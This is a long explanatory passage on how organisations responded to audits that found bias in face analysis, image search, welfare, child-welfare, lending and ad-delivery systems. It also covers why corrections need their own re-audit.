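Essex could also act more easily than the national police chiefs because it decides when to send out its own cameras, and a pause affected only its own operations. The threshold for the national database affects every force that searches it, and they all noticed when the number of matches fell. The people at risk from false matches had no comparable way to object, since they didn't know that the threshold had changed or, in most cases, that police had searched their photos.

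## What developers did after an audit found bias, and why some did not act

UK police chiefs corrected for bias in their face searches, then undid the correction when police forces complained about losing leads. Other organisations that learned of a bias have repaired the product, fixed only the example that made the news, abandoned the system or kept the findings to themselves. Their choice seems to have depended more on who knew about the bias and what they would lose by correcting it than on how large it was.

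### Repairs to face analysis software

The best-documented repair followed a test of software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two photo collections that researchers commonly used for such tests contained about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker.

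The products were correct about 88% to 94% of the time overall. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the people in the photos, accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. To check whether poor photography in some countries explained this, the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. The pattern was the same, and everyone Microsoft's product misclassified there was a darker-skinned woman.

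In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a copy of their paper that did not name them, and gave them time to respond. The New York Times named them in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photos and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows how often each product got a person's gender wrong.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
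|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the paper. The new versions did not perform worse on men, and each product's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The companies' statements suggest that they achieved this mostly by training on more varied photos.

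The gap between the named and unnamed companies suggests that the audit caused the repairs, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Both made fewer errors overall in 2018 than IBM and Face++ had in 2017. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had spoken publicly about the first audit. Testing all five companies in both years would have shown whether the named ones improved more, although the two groups might still have differed in other ways.

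More direct evidence, however, suggests that the audits helped prompt the new versions. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. IBM released its version 66 days after it received the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs a day apart in June. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once pressured each to keep up with the others. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, later found that Amazon had also released a new version after its audit, while Clarifai, whose gender classification nobody had audited before, had larger gaps.

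The repairs also fixed less than the headline figures suggest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the researchers counted the more likely answer for every face. Raji and Buolamwini's figures leave out any photo in which a product found no face, so they would not show whether a product often failed to detect darker-skinned women.

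Guessing gender is also a different task from matching one photo with another. When NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019, it found that false match rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. To get more varied training data, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a collection for face recognition.

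### A patch for one search term

In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington compared the people in image search results for 45 occupations with the people who do those jobs. *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015) reported that women made up 11% of the top 100 Google results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives. The researchers found that unbalanced results could shift people's beliefs about who does a job. The finding got a lot of attention, and the results for "CEO" became more balanced.

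Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested whether the improvement extended beyond that one search. They searched Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex for ten occupations from the earlier study, once by name and once with "United States" added. They collected more than 18,000 images. The extra words hardly change what the searcher is asking for, so a general correction should have worked for both versions.

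Google's results for "CEO" included a reasonable number of women, but its first results for "CEO United States" were almost all men, and those for "CEO UK" were all men. Bing's results had the same problem. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave noticeably different shares of women. Shah told the University of Washington that the team had wondered whether the bias had "only been fixed on the surface".

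Feng and Shah could see only the results, not how the search companies had produced them. Google may have adjusted the results for "CEO" by hand, or a longer query may have brought up different web pages, such as lists of the heads of the largest companies, who are mostly men. In either case, anyone who repeated the original search would have thought the problem was solved, while people who worded it differently still got the old results.

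To show that a general fix was possible, Feng and Shah wrote a procedure that reorders the results of any search for an occupation:

1. Keep the first image where it is.
2. Compare the share of women among the images placed so far with their share of the real workforce.
3. Find the next image in the list that shows someone of the underrepresented gender, and move it up to the next place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the list.

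They measured the remaining bias by comparing the share of women in the first *k* images with women's share of the workforce, for every value of *k*, and averaging the results. The comparison used Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they match. For "CEO United States" on Google, reordering the images cut the average from 0.172 to 0.021. For "primary school teacher United States" it fell only from 0.135 to 0.100, probably because reordering can't help much if the search has returned few images of men.

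This procedure needs a gender label for every image. The researchers compared five commercial and free labeling tools, and only Amazon's was accurate enough to use, and only for searches where it could find faces in most of the images. They paid people to label the rest. A search company would also have to decide that the results should match the current workforce rather than show equal numbers of men and women. But that decision would apply to every occupation, not just the one journalists had written about.

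### Withdrawal in Amsterdam

Amsterdam found a bias in a welfare model, corrected it, tested the corrected model on real applications and then dropped it (Guo, Geiger and Braun, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city wanted to use the model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer review, a choice caseworkers were already making. Its developers trained it on the city's past investigations. They left out nationality, gender and age, and used 15 other characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits.

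Although the model didn't use nationality, in tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gap almost disappeared. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also wasn't clearly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

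Withdrawal was easier for Amsterdam than it would have been for the UK police. Smart Check was still a pilot and the caseworkers were still there, so nobody lost a tool they had come to depend on. The city had also decided to measure bias during the pilot rather than rely on the good laboratory results. But because the model failed on both fairness and usefulness, the case doesn't show whether the city would have given up a biased model that caught much more fraud. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on. It objected to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, so reweighting could not have resolved its objection.

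Some of the face analysis companies also withdrew products, but two years after the evidence of bias appeared. In June 2020, during large protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its software to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had passed a law on the subject. Campaigners and politicians had been citing *Gender Shades* as evidence in their letters to companies and agencies, but the companies acted only when the political pressure was at its height.

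### A child-welfare audit that nobody published

An audit can create public pressure only if the public sees it. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas, the auditing firm behind the study of Barcelona's employment agency, examined a system that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. An international institution that had funded the system asked for the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country or the institution, because Eticas is still bound by confidentiality.

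The system scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it gave local offices a list of children to prioritise, generally those in the top 5% for estimated risk. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, but staff understood the score as a measure of how vulnerable the child was. The developers had tried five possible targets and picked this one because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to what they cared about. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, for example because it has no places or nobody reports their case.

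The developers advertised a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But at the cut-off staff used, the model missed 27% of the children who were later separated from their families. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, so the lists of flagged children are less informative than one would expect from a score of 0.94. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. If the model flagged the top 5%, or 5,000 children, it would catch 219 of those 300 and miss the other 81. More than 95% of the flagged children would never be separated, though some might still need help.

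The auditors also found large differences between groups:

- The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the records probably left them out.
- It gave Indigenous children higher scores than other children, although the developers had deliberately left out Indigenous status.
- It was almost nine times as likely to give a child a high-risk score if a relative had been in contact with the child protection agency.
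- It used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers.
- It scored children aged 16 and 17 every month, although the developers had left that age group out of both training and testing.

Some of these differences may reflect real risks. A family's history with the agency, for example, could be a good reason to check on a child, but using it could also keep a family under suspicion for years after one contact. The auditors recommended telling staff what the score actually predicted and how many children it missed, measuring its accuracy for each group, and recording Indigenous and migrant status for use only in evaluations.

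Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone adopted these recommendations. The ministry may have quietly fixed the model, but caseworkers, families and courts had no way to find out, and if it hadn't, no one outside could ask why. Readers can't check the auditors' account either, because they don't know which system it describes. Eticas has a commercial interest in showing that audits are needed, but it also had nothing to gain from the six years of silence.

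A second Eticas audit, of a national system that matched job seekers with vacancies, was also withheld. Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, found that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. Because that audit was published, a hospital that uses Robot Laura can warn its doctors even if the developer does nothing.

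### How often audits lead to change

Well-known cases such as *Gender Shades* make audits seem more effective than they usually are, because people write about the audits that had an effect. In their review of AI audits, Birhane and colleagues call concrete consequences such as recalls, redesigns and bans "fairly uncommon". Because it is hard to trace what an audit caused, they counted even media coverage as impact. Under a stricter definition, fewer audits would have counted as having an impact.

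The review by Birhane and colleagues helps explain why academic audits so often change nothing. Researchers mostly aim to publish a paper, and they rarely demand a particular change. The academic audits with the most visible effects publicly named a company or product, and journalists, campaigners or regulators then took them up. Some audits of datasets have also clearly succeeded. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection widely used to train image software, withdrew it after an audit, and Microsoft took down a collection of celebrity faces after an investigation by the Financial Times. Birhane and colleagues mostly couldn't tell what happened after companies hired auditing firms, because the firms didn't say.

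A low rate of visible change could partly reflect secrecy. A company that hires an auditor, fixes the fault and tells nobody would look the same from outside as one that ignores the report. Academic audits may also take years to have an effect, and the studies in the review dated from 2018 to 2022.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different evidence. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of the tools that auditors use, concludes that accountability after an audit is "far from a given reality" and calls for investment in shared tools, standards and policy. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares AI audits with those in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concludes that audits are unlikely to produce accountability unless someone pays attention to how the institutions around them work. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports this, since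 plants cut emissions when honest auditors reported to a regulator that could close the plants.

### Legal reasons for doing nothing

Companies have a legal reason to avoid learning about a bias. Cathy O'Neil told The Markup that the lawyers who turn down her audits for fear of losing deniability said they didn't want to be "the next cigarette company". They meant the tobacco firms, whose opponents used the firms' own research on the harms of smoking against them in court. An audit report could similarly show that a company knew about a disparity, when it found out and what alternatives it had considered.

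O'Neil's account is second-hand, and a company might blame its lawyers when it doesn't want to pay. But the account is consistent with what happened in New York, where some employers paid for audits of their hiring tools and then declined to publish the results. The same fear helps explain why so many findings stay secret. Nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, according to The Markup. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, said she had turned down work when clients insisted on reviewing the audit before its release.

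Fear of legal liability mostly discourages companies from looking for bias. Once a company has the audit report, the legal risk should push it to act, since ignoring a known problem looks worse in court than not knowing about it. However, that pressure works only if the company has a lawful way to fix the problem.

In the United States, some remedies for bias are illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer whose hiring tool gives women lower scores therefore can't lower the pass mark for women, even though that would be the quickest way to equalize selection rates.

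Discarding a test after seeing the results is also risky. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue, so it threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued instead, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of race. To do so lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the test's effect on Black candidates, and the disparity alone wasn't enough. It also needed evidence that the test was unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity.

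The ruling gives employers wide latitude to fix a biased tool. The court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to every group while designing it. An employer can also change a rule for everyone. For example, if a hiring tool deducts points for career breaks that are irrelevant to the job, dropping the deduction helps men with career breaks as well as women. The legal risk is greatest when an organisation waits to make changes until it knows who has succeeded and who has not, or treats people with the same score differently. Even so, a cautious lawyer may see a risk in both acting and not acting, and advise the client not to look for bias, particularly now that federal agencies are abandoning the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule.

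### Accuracy, revenue and the dispute over Upstart

The face analysis companies named in the audit did not have to choose between fairness and accuracy, because their fairer products were also more accurate. The lender Upstart and the monitor who examined its model disagreed about what to do when a fairer model might be slightly less accurate.

Upstart's online lending platform uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Its model considers education as well as the usual financial information. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published the results of a test with invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the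 method. It later agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending as an independent monitor.

The monitor had much better access than most outside auditors and published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative, a version of the model that would predict repayment about as well with a smaller disparity. It found versions that narrowed the gap and recommended that Upstart adopt one. Upstart declined, and the monitor wrote in its final report, in March 2024, that the two sides had reached an impasse.

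The monitor and Upstart disagreed about what it means for one model to predict repayment "as well" as another. A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which past loans happen to be in the test. The monitor argued that if an alternative model's accuracy falls within the range of uncertainty around the current model's, the lender can't show that the current model is better, and so has no good reason to keep the larger disparity. Upstart answered that even a slightly less accurate model would lose money for its partner banks and give some borrowers loans they can't afford.

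Invented figures show how both could have a point. Suppose each model predicts whether 100,000 past borrowers repaid. The current model predicts 90% of the outcomes correctly, and the alternative 89.84%. The margin of error for the current model is about 0.19 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could be from 89.81% to 90.19%. The alternative's accuracy falls inside that range, so it would pass the monitor's test.

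But both models made predictions about the same people, so comparing them only on the borrowers where they disagree is more informative. Suppose there are 2,000 such borrowers, and the current model is right about 1,080 and the alternative about 920. If the models were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. So the current model probably is more accurate, as Upstart would say, even though the ranges overlap.

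That doesn't settle whether the difference is large enough to matter. In this example, the lender would make 160 more mistakes per 100,000 borrowers. Many people would accept that if the alternative approved thousands more creditworthy Black applicants, but many would not if it approved only a few dozen more. At the time, the official commentary on federal lending rules asked whether the lender's business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Upstart could argue that a less accurate model would not meet its need "as well", and the monitor could argue that "reasonably" allows for a small loss of accuracy.

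The monitor's approach gives companies a rule they can't easily bend. Without one, a lender could reject every alternative model for any loss of accuracy, however small. But the rule depends heavily on the amount of data. A lender that tested its models on only a few thousand loans would have a wider margin of error than one that used millions, so it would have to accept a much larger loss of accuracy. It would be more consistent to decide in advance how much accuracy a lender should give up for a given reduction in the disparity. Neither the monitor nor the campaign groups could impose such a decision, because Upstart had agreed to be examined but not to follow the monitor's recommendations.

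### When nobody owns the fix

People who know about a bias can't always correct it. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. Many said their organisations rewarded speed and enforced ethical standards weakly. They often had to justify work on fairness to colleagues worried about deadlines and budgets, and good intentions at the start of a project faded as it went on. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, and people may prefer to blame their employer for a bias they overlooked themselves. But Raji described the same difficulty from the auditor's side when she told The Markup that it takes "a lot of energy" to turn audit results into accountability.

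Responsibility is even harder to assign when several organisations share a system. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold their software as an online service, so each could improve the results for all its users by releasing a new version. Their customers could not do this. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that the services didn't let customers adjust the threshold at which the software called a face male or female. A business that had built an app on one of these services could have measured the bias accurately, but its only remedy would have been to change supplier.

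Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a similar problem with a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Different organisations supply its data, models and services, and the assessors asked which of them would be responsible for correcting bad advice after it reached a farmer. The child-welfare system also involved several organisations, including the ministry that ran it, the institution that paid for it and the agencies whose records it used. Any of them could have assumed that another was responsible for acting on the audit.

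Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the organisations that fund such systems are best placed to break the deadlock. A German development programme had Eticas assess 13 AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, most of them at an early stage. The project teams shared their code and data, and many of the proposed fixes were cheap. For example, Eticas recommended including more women in the training data for a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda. This is much easier to do before farmers start to rely on the results. But a funder also paid for the child-welfare audit, so access and money are not enough if the funder can keep the report to itself. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants.

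## Why a correction needs its own test

An organisation that accepts responsibility for a bias and changes its system still has to find out whether the change worked. The first audit can't show this, because the auditor tested the old version.

Suppose the company whose hiring tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women wants equal selection rates. It could add ten women to the list of recommended applicants but never interview them, which would improve the measure without improving how the company treats women. It could advance only 40 men, which would close the gap without helping any woman. Or it could advance more women under 40 and fewer women over 40, which would shift the harm to older women. The impact ratio would be 1 in each case, so all three corrections would look successful in a re-audit (a second measurement, made after the change) that reported only that ratio.

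### How Meta changed its housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the ad. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that this software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when it delivered housing ads. Meta settled within a week. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

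The system works by changing bids. Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, the ads that could fill it compete in an auction. Each ad's total bid is the value of the space to the advertiser plus a score for the ad's quality. Meta's engineers explain the process in a technical paper (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*):

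1. Meta calculates each group's share of the eligible audience, giving more weight to people who see more ads.
2. As the ad runs, VRS counts its impressions by group. An impression is one showing of the ad. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
3. VRS compares each group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience. Half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, is the variance. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is (10% + 10%)/2 = 10%.
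4. Before each auction, one model aims to reduce the gender variance and another the race variance. They use a summary of the user's activity that leaves out race and gender. If both models favour showing the ad to this user, VRS multiplies the advertiser's part of the bid to make the ad more likely to win. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a stronger version, lowers it.
5. After the auction, VRS adds any new impressions to its counts and repeats the process.

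In a two-week live test, the stronger version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. A simulation had predicted reductions of 92% and 68%, so without the live test, Meta's engineers would have overestimated the correction's effect.

The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, this variance be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, according to the Justice Department. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays, checks the results. Meta's vice president of civil rights reported that Guidehouse had twice confirmed in 2023 that the system met the agreed standards (Austin (2023), *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

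### What an outside test of Meta's system found

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. The targets measure impressions (how many times an ad is shown) rather than reach (how many different people see it). If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each receive half the impressions. The settlement doesn't stop Meta from closing a gap by showing an ad to fewer people.

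The targets also count small and large ads equally. In a sample of 32,867 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues claim only that the settlement allows this, not that Meta did it.

They then tested the system itself. Advertisers must declare housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run a real one without VRS. Instead, they used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and ran each one twice, once declared as housing and once not. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts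 of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from location. They tested each ad for both race and gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

VRS reduced the racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

This success is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. They couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS, which makes those ads look close to the target. The estimate is still probably about right, because it put the Black share of the eligible audience at 42%, and Black voters made up about 43% of the listed people whom Meta had matched to real accounts.

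VRS also reduced the number of people who saw each ad by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These two figures measure nearly the same effect, because every ad had the same budget. Without VRS, the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black women. In four of the six comparisons for this ad, VRS narrowed the gap while reducing the number of viewers in both groups.

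Six comparisons of one ad show that this can happen, but not how often it happens to housing ads. The two copies of each ad also went to different people, so competition from other advertisers could have affected individual results. If no better correction existed, a regulator might accept reaching 10% fewer people in return for a large cut in racial disparity.

The researchers therefore tried a simpler approach. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign using VRS. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. This suggests that Meta's design caused the loss of viewers, and that reducing the disparity didn't require it.

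Splitting budgets equally doesn't guarantee equal impressions. Meta also doesn't let housing advertisers in the US target people by gender, so it would have to split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race that it already makes.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in October 2023, with no legal targets to meet. In the researchers' test, VRS had much less effect on these ads than on housing ads. When they declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared the same ad as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS.

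Guidehouse could not have discovered most of this because, according to Imana and colleagues, it recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), the US civil rights group Upturn recommends measuring reach, ruling out levelling down, telling advertisers what the correction costs them and giving outside auditors enough data to check it.

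### Testing a correction on biased records

A re-audit that measures the right thing can still mislead if the auditor tests the correction on records that contain the original bias. Sariola, Button and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, using data from a field experiment on age discrimination. Economists had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants for each opening had comparable skills and experience but were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the two older groups combined. Age explains the difference, because the applicants were otherwise alike.

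Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a company might do to automate its past practice. They then applied a common correction called resampling, in which a developer randomly deletes records of rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. On the full dataset, this would mean deleting about 6,300 of the 21,945 rejections of older applicants. The callback rates would then be equal, but the remaining records would still include older people whom employers had rejected because of their age.

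The researchers tested the models by comparing false positive rates. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model recommends but who shouldn't have got a callback. If an employer rejected a good older applicant because of age and the model recommends that person, a test based on the employer's decisions counts the recommendation as a mistake. This makes the model seem more generous to older applicants than it is.

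Sariola and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate the problem. Suppose age bias explains 20 of the younger applicants' callbacks and 20 of the older applicants' rejections, and the model recommended 15 people from each set of 20.

| False positive rate | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the employers' decisions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 points |
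| After correcting the biased decisions | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 31.25 points |

The model makes the same recommendations in both rows. Only the standard for judging them has changed.

To correct the decisions in the real data, the researchers estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback, and repeated this until the two groups had equal callback rates. With an ordinary employer's records, they wouldn't have known when to stop, because the older and younger applicants might differ in their qualifications. In the field experiment, the two groups had the same qualifications, so their callback rates should have been equal.

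The table shows the results for models trained on resampled data. For the last two rows, the researchers selected records so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued.

| Model | Gap using employers' decisions | Gap using corrected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.1 points in favour of older applicants | 4.2 points against them |
| Random forest, with the original discrimination doubled | 3.8 points in favour | 13.3 points against |
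| Random forest, with unequal Spanish | 8 points in favour | 14.5 points against |
| Neural network, with unequal Spanish | 11 points in favour | 27 points against |

An auditor who used the employers' decisions would have concluded that resampling had gone too far and now favoured older people. The company might then have weakened the correction, even though it was already too weak.

Training the random forest on corrected decisions reduced the gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, with a small loss of accuracy. This result is less reliable than the warning about biased records, because the researchers used the same procedure to correct the training data and the test data. As printed, the procedure also changes the rejections of the older applicants whom age seems to have affected least, but by the paper's reasoning it should change the rejections of those whom age affected most. This may be a mistake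 in the write-up, but it makes the exact figures less certain. The models were also weak, scoring about 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods level down by default because they aim only to shrink the gap between groups. Suppose a hospital compares three versions of software that looks for cancer in scans.

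| Version | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 20 points |
| Levelled down | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 points |
| Improved for group B | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10 points |

Someone who looked only at the gap would choose the levelled-down version, which misses 20 more cancers in group A and finds no additional ones in group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum standard for every group. If the hospital required the software to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, only the version improved for group B would pass.

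In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured how much harm levelling down can do by testing several corrections on US census survey data, using models that predicted outcomes such as income and employment. One correction set a different threshold for each group to equalise both false positives and correct detections. It reduced the gap between combined groups of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but it also cut accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the group with the least accurate predictions.

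This happens because moving a threshold can't make a model better at distinguishing high earners from low earners. If the model does this less well in one group, the correction can match the error rates only by making predictions worse for the others. The loss of 13.3 points somewhat overstates the damage, since this correction was tuned for a kind of accuracy that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases. By that measure, accuracy fell 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group. An auditor who accepted a loss of at most one point of ordinary accuracy would have rejected the correction in over 98% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex.

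Making the better-off group worse off can be justified when that group's advantage comes from errors that harm other people. Suppose software that licenses taxi drivers wrongly approves 10 of 100 unsafe men and 2 of 100 unsafe women. Cutting the number of wrongly approved men to 2 doesn't help any woman who applies, but it protects passengers. The same reasoning can support a higher threshold for police face searches.

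Taking something from one group to give it to another also differs from levelling down, because the second group benefits. The hospital that chose patients for extra care had limited places, so it could admit sicker Black patients only by turning away some healthier white ones. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what happened to each group and who suffers from the errors, which can't be worked out from the size of the gap.

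### Human review as a correction

Organisations often respond to evidence of bias by promising that a person will check each result, as the Home Office did with police face searches. Human review can correct the bias only if the reviewers disagree with the system when it is unfair.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this when choosing job candidates. The experiment had 528 participants and covered 16 jobs, including systems analyst, nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and in some rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI model. The researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured candidates of one race.

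People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased model, but adopted the model's bias when it had one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, summarises the result as people choosing the candidates the model favoured up to 90% of the time.

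So people who were fair on their own didn't correct an unfair system. An employer could test its recruiters without the software, find no bias, and wrongly conclude that they would be a good safeguard against the software's bias.

The 90% figure is the highest in the study, not the average. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants who followed the model didn't have to pass over a better person. Recruiters might resist a plainly wrong recommendation, but when candidates are hard to tell apart, a recommendation can easily determine who is chosen. A recruiter who sees only a few cases may never notice the pattern in the recommendations.

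Professionals doing their real jobs may also do little to correct an algorithm's bias. Doctors could overrule the health-care algorithm's scores, but they barely raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black.

Human review can improve a fairness measure even when the reviewers add nothing useful. Suppose reviewers check the hiring tool's decisions on 100 men and 100 women, and reverse one decision in ten at random. Of the 50 men the tool recommended, 45 stay on the list and 5 rejected men join them, so the total is still 50. Of the 40 women it recommended, 36 stay and 6 rejected women join them, which makes 42. These random reversals raise the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.84.

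An employer could test whether review works by recording the tool's recommendation and the reviewer's decision separately, then comparing how often reviewers reverse recommendations for each group and whether those reversals were right. It could also hide the recommendations from some reviewers. If they choose differently from reviewers who saw the recommendations, the tool is influencing the people who are supposed to correct it.

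### What a re-audit must report

Tomar proposes nine things that a fairness audit should disclose, such as the alternatives that the auditor considered, the number of people whose group is unknown and the accuracy for the worst-off group. Together with the failures of other corrections, these suggest that a re-audit should report at least the following:

- Each group's results before and after the change, as numbers of people as well as ratios, so that readers can see who gained and who lost.
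- What the change did for people, such as how many got an interview or saw a housing ad, including the effect of any human review.
- The change in overall accuracy and cost, and who pays for it.
- Results for combined groups such as Black women, since a correction for race or sex alone may harm them.
- The source of the records that the auditor treated as correct, and how bias might have affected them.
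- How much the results vary when nobody has corrected anything.
- How many people's race or sex is unknown, before and after, and how the auditor dealt with them.

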